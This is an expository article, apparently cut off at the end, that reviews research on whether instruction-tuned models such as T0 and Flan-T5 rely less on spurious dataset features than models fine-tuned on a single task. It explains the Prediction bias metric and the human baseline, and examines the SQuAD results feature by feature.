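# Do instruction-tuned multi-task models such as T0 and Flan-T5 rely less on spurious features than single-task fine-tuned models?

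## Spurious features and the two ways of training

T0 (2021) and Flan-T5 (2022) are language models that were each trained on many tasks at once, using examples rewritten as instructions in plain English. T0's training data came from dozens of existing datasets, and Flan-T5's covered more than 1,800 tasks. The more usual practice had been to train a separate model for each task on one dataset. Such models often owe part of their high test scores to spurious features, which are accidental patterns in the dataset, and they make mistakes where those patterns don't hold. Training on many tasks might make a model less dependent on the patterns of any one dataset. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023), the most direct test of this, found that Flan-T5 depended on such patterns little more than people do, but that T0 depended on them more than models trained on one dataset.

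### Spurious features, shortcuts and reliance

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in a dataset but is not part of what the task asks for. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious feature instead of performing the task.

One well-known shortcut comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, or implies the truth of, another (the hypothesis). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, described the rule of answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. The rule gives the right answer for the premise "The banker near the judge saw the actor" and the hypothesis "The banker saw the actor", but the wrong one for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", because the second sentence swaps who visited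 whom.

Extractive question answering, in which a model copies the answer to a question out of a given passage, also has shortcuts. One of the shortcuts that Mikula and colleagues tested, which Jia and Liang proposed in 2017, is to pick a candidate answer close to the question's words in the passage. For the question "When did the bridge open?", the shortcut works on "The bridge opened in 1932" but fails on "The bridge, begun in 1923, carried no traffic until 1932", because the date nearest to "bridge" is 1923.

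Mikula and colleagues also define spurious features formally. A dataset is a set of inputs *x* with right answers *y*. In training, a model finds features that map each *x* to its *y* and fit the dataset. A feature is spurious if it fails to fit any valid example (*x*, *y*) of the task. This standard is strict because a single counterexample is enough, however rare such cases are in practice. A good score on a second dataset cannot prove that a feature is not spurious, since that dataset may lack counterexamples too.

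A model relies on a spurious feature to the extent that its accuracy depends on that feature pointing to the right answer. For example, a model that answers equally well whether or not the answer appears near words from the question does not rely on that proximity, even if using it would have helped.

Models learn shortcuts because few training examples contradict them. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples in MNLI, a large inference dataset, that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. The few examples that contradict a spurious pattern are called its minority examples. The 261 in MNLI may be less useful than their number suggests, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can get those right with a second shortcut, which is to answer "contradiction" when only the premise has a negation.

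### The tasks and the test sets

Three tasks recur in the experiments on this question, each with one standard training dataset.

- Extractive question answering, with SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about short passages. Version 2 adds questions that the passage does not answer.
- Natural language inference, with MNLI. Its sentence pairs come from several genres, and crowd workers helped to produce them. The labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral.
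- Paraphrase identification, with QQP (Quora Question Pairs). The model has to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing.

Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they are for the same task but come from another source. An in-distribution test set normally contains the same accidental patterns as the training set, so a shortcut learned in training also works on the test set. Researchers have therefore built challenge datasets, in which a known shortcut gives wrong answers.

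HANS is the challenge dataset for inference. McCoy and colleagues generated its 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. The overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the correct answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. In one pair where it gives the wrong answer, the premise is "The judges heard the actors resigned" and the hypothesis is "The judges heard the actors". The hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise but does not follow from it. Four models trained on MNLI were nearly always right on HANS when the correct answer was entailment, but when it was not, their accuracy was mostly below 10 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0 percent on pairs that swap subject and object.

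PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) plays the same role for paraphrase identification. A pair of this kind would be "the night train from Lyon to Paris" and "the night train from Paris to Lyon". The two phrases contain the same words but differ in meaning, so a model that relies on word overlap would wrongly label them paraphrases.

For AdversarialQA, a question-answering dataset, annotators wrote questions with a model in the loop and tried to fool it. The dataset's three parts are named after the models they worked against (BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa). It tests reliance on spurious features less cleanly than HANS, where each pair isolates one rule by design. An AdversarialQA question may be hard for any number of reasons, and Mikula and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial collection can introduce its own biases.

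### Training on one dataset

Both ways of training start from a pretrained model, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. T0 and Flan-T5 started from T5, which Google researchers described in 2020. T5 learned by filling in passages blanked out of about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text.

Single-task fine-tuning trains such a model further on one dataset for one task. Over many thousands of batches, the model produces answers and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the right answers more probable. Developers save copies during training and usually keep the one that does best on a held-back part of the same dataset. For example, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 steps per task in *The Flan Collection* and chose the final copy this way. Nothing in this procedure penalizes a shortcut, because the held-back examples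 contain the same accidental patterns as the rest.

A single-task model doesn't need a description of the task, because it has only one. When T5 trains on an inference dataset, its input is little more than the dataset's name followed by the two sentences.

### From T5 to T0 and Flan-T5

Multi-task training means training one model on several tasks or datasets together. In instruction tuning, each example is also written as a natural-language instruction. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) compares the two formats. The T5 input carries a tag, while the instruction version labels the premise and the hypothesis and adds "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" The aim is zero-shot use, in which a person gives the trained model an instruction for a new task without examples or further training. In in-context learning, by contrast, the prompt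 also includes a few solved examples, and the model adapts to them without any change to its weights.

T0's developers built it from T5 in two steps. T5 had only been trained to generate missing fragments of text, so they started with T5+LM, a version trained on another 100 billion tokens of ordinary text continuation. They then fine-tuned T5+LM on a training mixture, the set of datasets on which a multi-task model trains. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) describes how they built the mixture. Volunteers wrote an average of about eight templates per dataset. One template for QQP is written as a question from a Quora administrator who wants to know whether two posts can be merged. Some templates reverse the task and ask for a plausible question to a given answer. The developers filled the templates with examples, shuffled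 the examples from all the datasets together, limited the weight of the largest datasets, and trained the model to produce the target text. The main model has 11 billion parameters.

T0 has three variants, which differ only in their training datasets. T0 itself was trained on 39 datasets covering question answering, paraphrase identification, sentiment, summarization, topic classification and generating text from structured data. T0+ adds ten datasets that OpenAI used to evaluate GPT-3, making 49. T0++ adds six more from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, making 55. All three leave out natural language inference so that it can serve as a test of an unseen task.

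Flan-T5 also starts from the text-continuation version of T5, according to Longpre and colleagues, but its training mixture is far larger, at 1,836 tasks. The mixture combines three earlier collections: Flan 2021, which Wei and colleagues assembled; P3, the public pool of templates used for T0; and Super-Natural Instructions. It also adds dialogue, program synthesis and worked reasoning. Flan 2021, together with the dialogue and programming data, makes up 46 percent of the mixture by weight, P3 28 percent and Super-Natural Instructions 25 percent. T0 trained on instructions alone, whereas some of Flan-T5's training prompts also include solved examples. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

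The dataset lists in these papers show which of the datasets above each model had already seen.

| Dataset | T0 | T0+ | T0++ | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | no | version 2 | version 2 | versions 1 and 2 |
| AdversarialQA | yes | yes | yes | yes, through P3 |
| MNLI | no | no | no | yes |
| Other inference datasets | none | none | none | SNLI, ANLI, RTE and others |
| QQP | yes | yes | yes | yes |
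| PAWS | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Of the 39 datasets T0 trained on, 21 are question answering datasets, and eight of those are extractive (counting the three parts of AdversarialQA separately). SQuAD is not among them. Flan-T5 did train on SQuAD, so the number of training tasks is only one of the differences between the two models when they are compared on that dataset. Both models trained on the challenge datasets PAWS and AdversarialQA, so a good score there may come from training on the same kind of example. HANS is a fairer test for T0, which did not train on any inference data.

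### Two opposing expectations

Multi-task models might rely less on spurious features because these features are specific to particular datasets. The rule "many shared words means yes" reduces errors on MNLI but causes them on PAWS, and Flan-T5 had to fit both datasets with one set of weights. Training on a large mixture should therefore favor working out what the sentences mean, which helps on every dataset, over shortcuts that help on only some. Templates that reverse the task should have the same effect, since a rule for answering a question by picking the date nearest its words doesn't help a model write the question.

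T0's results on inference lend this some support. On RTE, a small inference dataset, its median accuracy across prompts was 81 percent, compared with 52 percent for T5+LM before instruction tuning. T0 was not trained on inference datasets, so it cannot have learned spurious features from them. It could still have learned a word-overlap rule from paraphrase data, and researchers disagree about how similar paraphrase and inference are. Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase datasets from training whenever they tested on inference. Sanh and colleagues kept them, arguing that a paraphrase has to hold in both directions and entailment in only one.

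The counterargument is that different datasets can share spurious features. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that any crowdsourced inference dataset would encourage models to learn the overlap rule, because the shortage of counterexamples seemed to come from the collection method rather than from one genre of text. Mikula and colleagues raise the same concern about question-answering datasets, which may have similar collection methods or annotators with similar backgrounds. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) provides a concrete example. It compared three shortcuts in two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and NaturalQuestions. The shortcut based on the answer's position in the passage was the easiest to learn in both, except with the model RoBERTa on SQuAD.

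Adding datasets to a mixture dilutes each spurious feature when the features are unrelated, but adding more datasets that share the same one reinforces it. The number of tasks alone therefore doesn't determine the effect, and a mixture with eight extractive datasets could either weaken a shortcut or strengthen it.

A model trained on many tasks might still rely even on spurious features found in only one dataset. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset, not for each type of task, so the wording of an instruction can reveal which dataset an example comes from. A model could in principle learn a different shortcut for each dataset. An unfamiliar template on a new dataset would not provide this clue, so this kind of reliance would show up mainly on datasets the model had trained on.

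T0 and Flan-T5 are now old models, so results on them are historical, but these results are useful because the training mixtures are public and anyone can check the data used to train them. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues noted that prominent research increasingly relied on private data and that developers were turning to synthetic examples and human feedback. It is still an open question whether broader training reduces reliance on spurious features in newer models trained in those ways.

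## How reliance on a shortcut is measured in question answering

A direct way to test whether a model relies on a shortcut is to change the input so that the shortcut gives a wrong answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this by adding a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. In one passage, John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. An ensemble of BiDAF models answered correctly at first, but answered "Jeff Dean" after the researchers added a sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". With one such sentence added to each passage, the ensemble's average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, fell from 80.0 to 46.9 percent. Human readers' average fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 percent.

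Mikula and colleagues leave the passages unchanged. They split SQuAD's validation set, a held-back part of the dataset, into questions where a shortcut should help and questions where it should not, then compare a model's accuracy on the two groups. This method needs no new test data and works for any feature that a program can compute. However, the two groups contain different questions, so one may be harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Jia and Liang avoided this problem by comparing the same question with and without the misleading sentence.

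### From a feature to a score

To measure how far a model relies on one feature, Mikula and colleagues take these steps:

1. They write a heuristic, a small program that computes a number for each example. For word distance, this is the number of words between the right answer and the nearest word from the question.
2. They choose a threshold and split the 10,570 validation examples into those at or below it and those above it.
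3. They run the model on both groups and score its answers by exact match. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, introduced this score along with the dataset. An answer counts as correct only if it is identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles.
4. They draw 800 examples at random from one group, compute the model's accuracy on them, and repeat this 100 times. They do the same for the other group. Statisticians call this resampling bootstrapping.
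5. For each group, they take the 2.5 and 97.5 percent quantiles of the 100 accuracies. The interval between these contains the middle 95 percent of the results.
6. They take the distance between the two intervals, or zero if the intervals overlap.

The result is the model's Prediction bias for that feature. If *L* is the lower end of a group's interval and *U* the upper end, the formula is:

Prediction bias = max(0, *L*₁ − *U*₂, *L*₂ − *U*₁)

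At most one of the two differences can be positive. The formula treats both groups the same way, so the score does not show which group the model did better on. Mikula and colleagues report the accuracy on the worse group alongside the score.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model's accuracy lies between 84 and 89 percent on the easier group and between 74 and 80 percent on the harder one. The first difference is 84 − 80 = 4 and the second is 74 − 89 = −15, so the Prediction bias is 4 points. The midpoints of the intervals, 86.5 and 77, differ by 9.5 points.

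The score is deliberately cautious. Mikula and colleagues put the probability that the true gap is at least as large as the score at 0.975 × 0.975, or about 95 percent. The drawback is that small gaps get a score of zero, so a zero doesn't show that a model is equally accurate on both groups. For a model with an accuracy of about 80 percent, the standard error on 800 examples is 1.4 points, so each interval extends about 2.8 points either side of the mean, and accuracy on the two groups must differ by more than about 5.5 points before the score rises above zero. Larger samples would narrow the intervals and raise the scores, so scores from different studies are comparable only if the sample size is the same.

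### The seven features

Mikula and colleagues took five of their seven features from earlier studies and added two of their own, the number of matching named entities and the position of the question's subject. Their appendix gives the threshold and the size of the harder group for six of the seven.

| Feature | What the heuristic computes | Threshold | Examples in the harder group |
|---|---|---|---|
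| Word distance | Words between the answer and the nearest question word | 7 | 1,651 (16%) |
| Shared words | Number of different words that occur in both the question and the passage | 3 | 3,281 (31%) |
| Answer position | Which sentence of the passage contains the answer | not listed | not listed |
| Keyword similarity | Similarity between the words of the question and those of the answer, with rare words counting for more | 0.1 | 954 (9%) |
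| Answer length | Length of the answer | 4 | 3,124 (30%) |
| Matching named entities | Number of names in the passage that are of the type the question asks for, such as personal names for "Who" | 0 | 5,006 (47%) |
| Subject position | Whether the answer comes before the question's subject, after it, or after several mentions of it | 1 | 1,672 (16%) |

Simple shortcuts include choosing a short phrase, something from the first two sentences, or any name of the right type. Each would often give the correct answer on SQuAD.

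To choose a threshold, Mikula and colleagues tried every whole number in a feature's range, and steps of 0.1 between 0 and 1. They kept the value that gave the highest Prediction bias for BERT-Base (the smaller standard version of BERT) fine-tuned on SQuAD. Each group normally had to contain at least 1,600 examples, twice the number in a sample. They allowed a smaller group when only one threshold gave a significant gap, which is why keyword similarity has a group of only 954.

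The heuristics only roughly approximate the shortcuts. The word-distance shortcut fails on the earlier example "The bridge, begun in 1923, carried no traffic until 1932", but the heuristic puts this example in the easier group because the seven words between "bridge" and "1932" are right at the threshold. The heuristic measures only the distance to the right answer, not whether a wrong answer is closer. Such misplaced examples make the two groups more alike and probably lower the score.

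Two other heuristics are even less closely tied to a shortcut. Mikula and colleagues included named entities because they suspected that several names of the right type might confuse a model. But a threshold of 0 separates passages with no matching name from passages with at least one, so it groups passages with one candidate together with passages with ten. The shared-words heuristic compares the question with the whole passage and doesn't single out any candidate answer. A gap on this feature could mean that models find answers by matching words, or that questions are harder when they paraphrase the passage heavily.

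All seven models in the main comparison scored 0.0 on answer position. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* mostly found position the easiest of three shortcuts to learn. However, that experiment used training examples selected so that only one of the three shortcuts worked, and estimated how many bits it takes to communicate the right answers once the inputs are known. A shortcut that is easy to learn from such examples can still have little effect on a model trained on all of SQuAD, where other examples contradict it. There might also be a gap too small to show up in the score.

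### Weak models and relative gaps

A model can have a low Prediction bias because it answers few questions correctly. A model that answers 10 percent of questions correctly in both groups scores zero. One with 30 percent accuracy on the easier group can't score above 30, however much it depends on the shortcut. Training can also lower the score by making a model worse at the easier questions without making it better at the harder ones.

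In one experiment, Mikula and colleagues retrained BERT-Base to rely less on keyword similarity. They used LearnedMixin, a method meant to stop a model from learning what a second, deliberately biased model already predicts. The Prediction bias for keyword similarity fell from 2.6 to 0.0 points, but accuracy on the harder group, where the shortcut fails, also fell, from 75.4 to 72.3 percent. The retrained model has no measured bias for this feature but is less accurate on both groups, so Mikula and colleagues advise against using the score without a measure of accuracy.

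Differences in accuracy also complicate comparisons between models, because Prediction bias is an absolute gap in percentage points. Two results on word distance illustrate this. The base version of RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, had a Prediction bias of 6.6 points after training on SQuAD and was right on 77.8 percent of the harder group. The large version, trained on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, had a smaller gap of 5.2 points but was right on only 52.2 percent of the harder group. Adding each model's gap to its harder-group accuracy gives a cautious estimate of its accuracy on the easier group, 84.4 percent for the first model and 57.4 percent for the second. The gap is 7.8 percent of that estimate for the first model and 9.1 percent for the second. The SQuAD model therefore relies more on word distance by the absolute measure, but the TriviaQA model relies more on it by the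 relative measure.

Both measures are reasonable. The absolute gap is how many more questions in a hundred a model gets wrong when the shortcut stops working, while the relative drop is the share of its correct answers that it loses. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reuses the procedure but reports the relative drop. The choice of measure matters little when comparing models of similar accuracy, but it matters a lot when comparing a model trained on SQuAD with one not trained on it.

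### The human reference

Some of a model's gap may come from questions that are harder. To estimate how much, Mikula and colleagues also compute Prediction bias for people, using the answers that Rajpurkar and colleagues collected from crowd workers, at least three for each validation question. They score each annotator's answers against the other annotators' answers, as they would a model's, and keep the lowest Prediction bias. They regard a reduction in a model's Prediction bias as meaningful only down to this human level.

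The human score is between 0.0 and 0.7 points for six of the features, but 13.6 for answer length. Any sizable model score on those six is therefore well above the human level. However, the human scores have the same limitation as the models' scores, so people could still find one group several points harder without the scores reflecting it.

Answer length is different because a long answer has more places where it could reasonably begin and end. Most of the mismatches Rajpurkar and colleagues found between annotators were about these boundaries, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". The annotators agreed exactly on 80.3 percent of validation questions, but their average F1 score was 90.5 percent, so many of the mismatched answers still overlapped. Human F1 was higher for names of people (95.4 percent) and dates (93.9 percent) than for clauses (84.5 percent) and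 verb phrases (82.4 percent). Exact match counts an answer with one extra word as completely wrong, so disagreement about boundaries produces a large gap between scores on short and long answers.

A model with a gap of about 13 points on answer length may therefore have learned no shortcut. Another experiment supports this reading. Mikula and colleagues retrained BERT-Base on SQuAD after repeating examples from the smaller answer-length group until both groups were the same size. The Prediction bias fell from 12.5 to 6.9 points, but accuracy on the harder group rose only from 69.0 to 69.8 percent. Most of the change came from worse answers to the easier questions. If a preference for short answers had been the main cause of the errors on long ones, balancing the data should have raised accuracy on the long ones more.

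The human figures are uncertain. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced the second version of SQuAD, notes that scoring a single annotator probably underestimates human accuracy. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, make the same criticism. An annotator's answer has to match a reference answer from another annotator, while a model's answer can match any reference answer. This handicap would cancel out in the gap if it were equal in both groups, but it is probably larger for long answers because people can choose their boundaries in more ways. The 13.6 gap may therefore overstate how much harder the long answers are. Taking the lowest value among the annotators has the opposite effect.

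### Limits of the measure

Prediction bias is only a lower bound on the gap between a model's scores on easier and harder questions. It leaves out the part of the gap that falls within the two intervals, and the search for a threshold may have missed the split with the largest gap. The search also used only BERT-Base, so if another model starts to fail at a word distance of 12 instead of 7, the groups chosen for BERT-Base will partly hide this. BERT-Base's bias scores may be slightly too high by comparison, because Mikula and colleagues chose the thresholds and measured the scores on the same examples.

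The measure covers only known features, so a model could score zero on all seven and still rely on another. This matters when comparing training regimes, because researchers found most of the known features by studying the errors of models trained on SQuAD. A model trained on other data may have learned different shortcuts, and a low score would then reflect the choice of features rather than less reliance on shortcuts.

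The features also overlap. When Mikula and colleagues balanced the training data by answer length alone, the score for keyword similarity also fell, by 1.8 of its original 2.6 points, probably because longer answers have more chances to share a word with the question. The seven scores are therefore not independent, and their average needs careful interpretation. Answer length contributes 1.9 of the 2.2 points in the human average. A model's average can also depend heavily on answer length, the one feature that is partly a real difficulty. Mikula and colleagues also caution against ranking features whose scores are close.

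Finally, they trained each model only once. They suggest that this may have widened the intervals and made the scores smaller. But drawing new samples of test questions can't measure how much a second training run would have changed the model, and that run could have produced a higher or lower score. Differences of a few tenths of a point between two models are therefore weak evidence that one way of training is better.

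## T0 and Flan-T5 compared with models fine-tuned on SQuAD

Mikula and colleagues measured seven models' Prediction bias, the gap between a model's accuracy on easier and harder SQuAD questions. They fine-tuned five of the models on SQuAD: BERT-Base, RoBERTa-Base, RoBERTa-Large, T5-Large and ELECTRA-Base. They used the other two, T0 and Flan-T5-Large, without further training.

Averaged over the seven features, Flan-T5 had a Prediction bias of 2.3 points, almost the same as the 2.2 for humans. T0 had a bias of 5.1, higher than any model fine-tuned on SQuAD (2.8 to 4.0). Mikula and colleagues concluded that multi-task learning does not necessarily reduce reliance on spurious features or improve accuracy on the harder questions.

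The table gives the Prediction bias in points for each feature. The last row gives exact-match accuracy on the harder group in percent, averaged over the seven features.

| Feature | BERT-Base | RoBERTa-Base | ELECTRA-Base | T5-Large | RoBERTa-Large | T0 | Flan-T5-Large | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 12.5 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Word distance | 8.6 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
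| Keyword similarity | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Matching named entities | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Shared words | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Subject position | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer position | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
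| Harder-group accuracy | 76.1 | 81.7 | 80.6 | 83.7 | 85.4 | 77.8 | 84.1 | 80.4 |

### Results by feature

Flan-T5 scored between 0.0 and 0.3 on keyword similarity, named entities and shared words, below the human level on all three. Its gap was larger than the human one only on word distance, where its 1.9 points were less than half of T5-Large's 4.7. On answer length it equaled the human score, which is higher than the scores of all five SQuAD models. Those models may have learned where SQuAD's annotators tend to begin and end a long answer. Flan-T5 also trained on SQuAD, but only as a small part of its training mixture.

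T0 had the largest gaps of any model on answer length, keyword similarity, named entities and shared words. On the last three, its gaps were at least 1.7 times the largest among the SQuAD models. But its gap on word distance was 3.2, smaller than those of all five SQuAD models. Those five had their largest gaps on word distance, apart from answer length, so T0 relied less than they did on one of the features that affected them most. The average doesn't show this because it weights all seven features equally.

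The average also includes answer length, which partly reflects real difficulty. One way to allow for this is to count only the part of each score above the human score for the same feature. T0 then averages 2.8 points, BERT-Base 2.0, T5-Large 1.0, RoBERTa-Large 0.9 and Flan-T5 0.2. T0 still has the highest average and Flan-T5 the lowest, and Flan-T5's advantage over the SQuAD models is clearer than in the raw averages.

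A model can have a larger gap without being less accurate on the harder questions. T0 averaged 77.8 percent on the harder groups, slightly above BERT-Base's 76.1. On the four features where T0 had the largest gaps, it was within 2 points of BERT-Base on the harder questions and 2 to 4 points ahead on the easier ones, where accuracy is calculated by adding the gap to the harder-group accuracy. Most of T0's extra bias relative to BERT-Base therefore comes from higher accuracy on questions where the shortcut should help.

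T0 compares less favorably with T5-Large. On the same four features, T0 was behind by 2 to 5 points on the easier questions and by 6 to 9 points on the harder ones. Whatever its cause, this gap is a reason to choose T5-Large over T0 for this task.

### The models fine-tuned on SQuAD

Prediction bias varies among the five SQuAD models even though they share a training dataset. BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base are similar in size, but RoBERTa-Base's pretraining used much more text. RoBERTa-Base had an average bias of 3.5 points, compared with 4.0 for BERT-Base, and its accuracy on the harder groups was 5.6 points higher. Its bias for named entities, however, was higher, at 3.2 points compared with 2.5. Mikula and colleagues speculate that more pretraining might lead a model to solve an easier version of the problem, such as picking out a name of the right type, but a 0.7-point difference based on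 one training run of each model is weak evidence for this.

Larger models also had lower bias. RoBERTa-Large's bias averaged 2.8 points, 0.7 less than RoBERTa-Base's, with most of the improvement on named entities and word distance. Mikula and colleagues attribute a reduction of 1.2 points to size, but that is the difference between RoBERTa-Large and BERT-Base, and BERT-Base also had less pretraining data. The pretraining method made little difference. ELECTRA-Base averaged 3.4 points, almost the same as RoBERTa-Base, and was less biased on four of the seven features.

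Mikula and colleagues also tested these five models out of distribution, on the question-answering datasets AdversarialQA, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. Average F1 scores ranged from 47.9 percent for BERT-Base to 61.3 percent for T5-Large. Models with lower bias mostly did better, but T5-Large beat RoBERTa-Large by 3 points despite a slightly higher average bias (3.0 against 2.8). That difference in bias is too small to show that T5-Large relies more on spurious features, but the comparison does show that a model can do clearly better on other datasets without relying measurably less on such features. T0 and Flan-T5 are both based on T5, so high accuracy on unfamiliar datasets would not be enough to show that they avoid shortcuts.

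### Flan-T5 had trained on SQuAD

Flan-T5's training mixture included SQuAD's training questions, so SQuAD's validation questions are in-distribution for it, as they are for the five fine-tuned models. They are out-of-distribution for T0.

Flan-T5's score is therefore evidence only about whether training on SQuAD along with many other tasks leads to less reliance on shortcuts than training on SQuAD alone. The result favors multi-task training, because all six models could have learned SQuAD's accidental patterns, and the one that also trained on some 1,800 other tasks had the lowest average bias. The score can't show that practice on other tasks teaches a model to answer SQuAD questions without shortcuts.

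T0 was not trained on SQuAD, which can affect its score in two ways. It could not learn spurious features from SQuAD itself, which should reduce its reliance on them. It also could not learn what SQuAD's annotators count as an answer, which may lower its score more on some kinds of question than on others. That difference between kinds of question would look the same in the scores as reliance on a shortcut.

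The five fine-tuned models had a further advantage over T0 because they were selected for their performance on SQuAD. Mikula and colleagues checked the loss (a measure of error) on SQuAD validation data every 200 steps, stopped training after ten checks without improvement, and kept the best copy. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports that T0's developers chose their copy by its scores on T0's own training datasets. This difference probably affected accuracy more than bias.

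It would be fairer to compare T0 with models fine-tuned on a single dataset other than SQuAD. Mikula and colleagues trained three such versions of RoBERTa-Large, whose average bias on SQuAD ranged from 2.3 to 9.0 points, and T0's 5.1 is within that range. T0 therefore had more bias than the models trained on SQuAD, but not necessarily more than single-task models in general.

### T0 had trained on AdversarialQA

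T0 was not trained on SQuAD, but its training mixture included AdversarialQA, which is also an extractive question answering dataset. This helps to explain how T0 gave exactly the right words for more than 83 percent of the questions in the harder answer-position group.

AdversarialQA also makes T0's high bias more surprising. The RoBERTa-Large model that Mikula and colleagues trained only on AdversarialQA had an average bias of 2.3 points, lower than that of the version trained on SQuAD. If training on questions written to fool a model discourages shortcuts, T0 should have benefited too.

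T0 may have failed to learn to avoid the shortcuts because AdversarialQA was only a small part of its training mixture. The datasets differed in size by a factor of about a hundred, and larger ones generally had more weight. AdversarialQA has around 30,000 training questions, so other datasets with their own patterns could easily have outweighed it. Alternatively, T0 may have learned to avoid the shortcuts, and its gaps may have a different cause, such as the way it words its answers. The published scores are compatible with both explanations.

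AdversarialQA cannot account for the difference between T0 and Flan-T5, because Flan-T5 trained on it as well.

### Exact match and the wording of answers

Exact match may penalize T0 more than the SQuAD models for where answers begin and end. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA mark the beginning and end of the answer in the passage, and they learn from fine-tuning on SQuAD where its annotators usually put these boundaries. T0 generates the text of its answer. Its training templates for extractive tasks did require the exact words of the passage, but T0 was also trained on summarization and other tasks where it could answer in its own words.

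Choosing different answer boundaries would not affect Prediction bias if it lowered accuracy equally in both groups, but it probably lowers accuracy more on long answers, as it does for people. T0's gap of 16.7 points on answer length is only 3.1 points above the human gap. Even without a shortcut, T0 could show this difference if it chose different boundaries slightly more often than people do.

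The same problem may affect keyword similarity, which overlaps with answer length. Whether it affects named entities is less clear. Because names have more obvious boundaries than clauses, a model unfamiliar with SQuAD's conventions might do worse on passages that contain no name of the type asked for. But when Mikula and colleagues balanced BERT-Base's training data by answer length, its bias on named entities rose by 1.6 points instead of falling.

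There are two reasons to doubt that the wording of its answers explains all of T0's extra bias. First, human annotators also disagree about where answers start and end, yet their gaps on keyword similarity, named entities and shared words are all below 1 point, while T0's are between 4.3 and 5.7. Second, if T0 often added or left out words, its exact-match scores would be low for every feature, but it scored at least 75 percent on the harder group for every feature except answer length. T5-Large and Flan-T5 also generate their answers and have small gaps on the three features above, so generating answers is not enough to produce T0's gaps. However, both had learned SQuAD's conventions from its training data.

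Mikula and colleagues report only exact match for these comparisons. F1 scores for each group would help explain T0's gaps, because F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap the reference. If the gaps shrank a lot under F1, answer boundaries would be the likely cause.

### Size, prompts and the number of tasks

Mikula and colleagues tested a Flan-T5 in the same size class as T5-Large, which has about 770 million parameters. They do not state the size of their T0, but its developers released versions with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, so it was at least about four times as large as T5-Large. Size probably does not explain T0's higher bias, because the larger RoBERTa model was less biased than the smaller one. But that comparison covers only two fine-tuned models and may not apply to models used without fine-tuning.

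It would still help to know which version of T0 they ran. On RTE, the small inference dataset mentioned earlier, the 11-billion-parameter version had a median accuracy of 81 percent across prompts, and the 3-billion version had 64 percent. If they ran the smaller one, its results may be weak evidence about the main model.

Mikula and colleagues also don't report the wording of their prompts, which can matter a great deal for T0. On CB, another small inference dataset, T0's median accuracy across prompts was 78.6 percent but its mean was only 70.1, so some prompts must have done much worse than the typical one. T0 may be steadier on extractive questions, which were part of its training. But a prompt that encourages full sentences could lower its exact-match score, probably unevenly. Because the paper gives one score per feature and no range across prompts, readers can't separate the effect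 of the prompt from that of the training.

Flan-T5 was trained on 1,836 tasks and T0 on 39 datasets, but this may not be why Flan-T5 relies less on shortcuts. Flan-T5's mixture also contains SQuAD, prompts with solved examples, inference data and worked reasoning, any of which could be the reason.

Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models of five sizes on random subsets of the Flan tasks, from 8 tasks up to the whole collection. Every subset included the question-answering and inference tasks on which they tested the models. Accuracy on these familiar tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined somewhat, though larger models peaked later and declined less. Accuracy on tasks left out of training kept rising in all but the smallest model. Flan-T5's training included SQuAD, so these results give little reason to think that the last 1,600 tasks improved its answers there. The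 experiments measured accuracy, however, and training on more tasks could reduce a model's reliance on spurious features without raising its overall accuracy.

### The closest comparison to a controlled experiment

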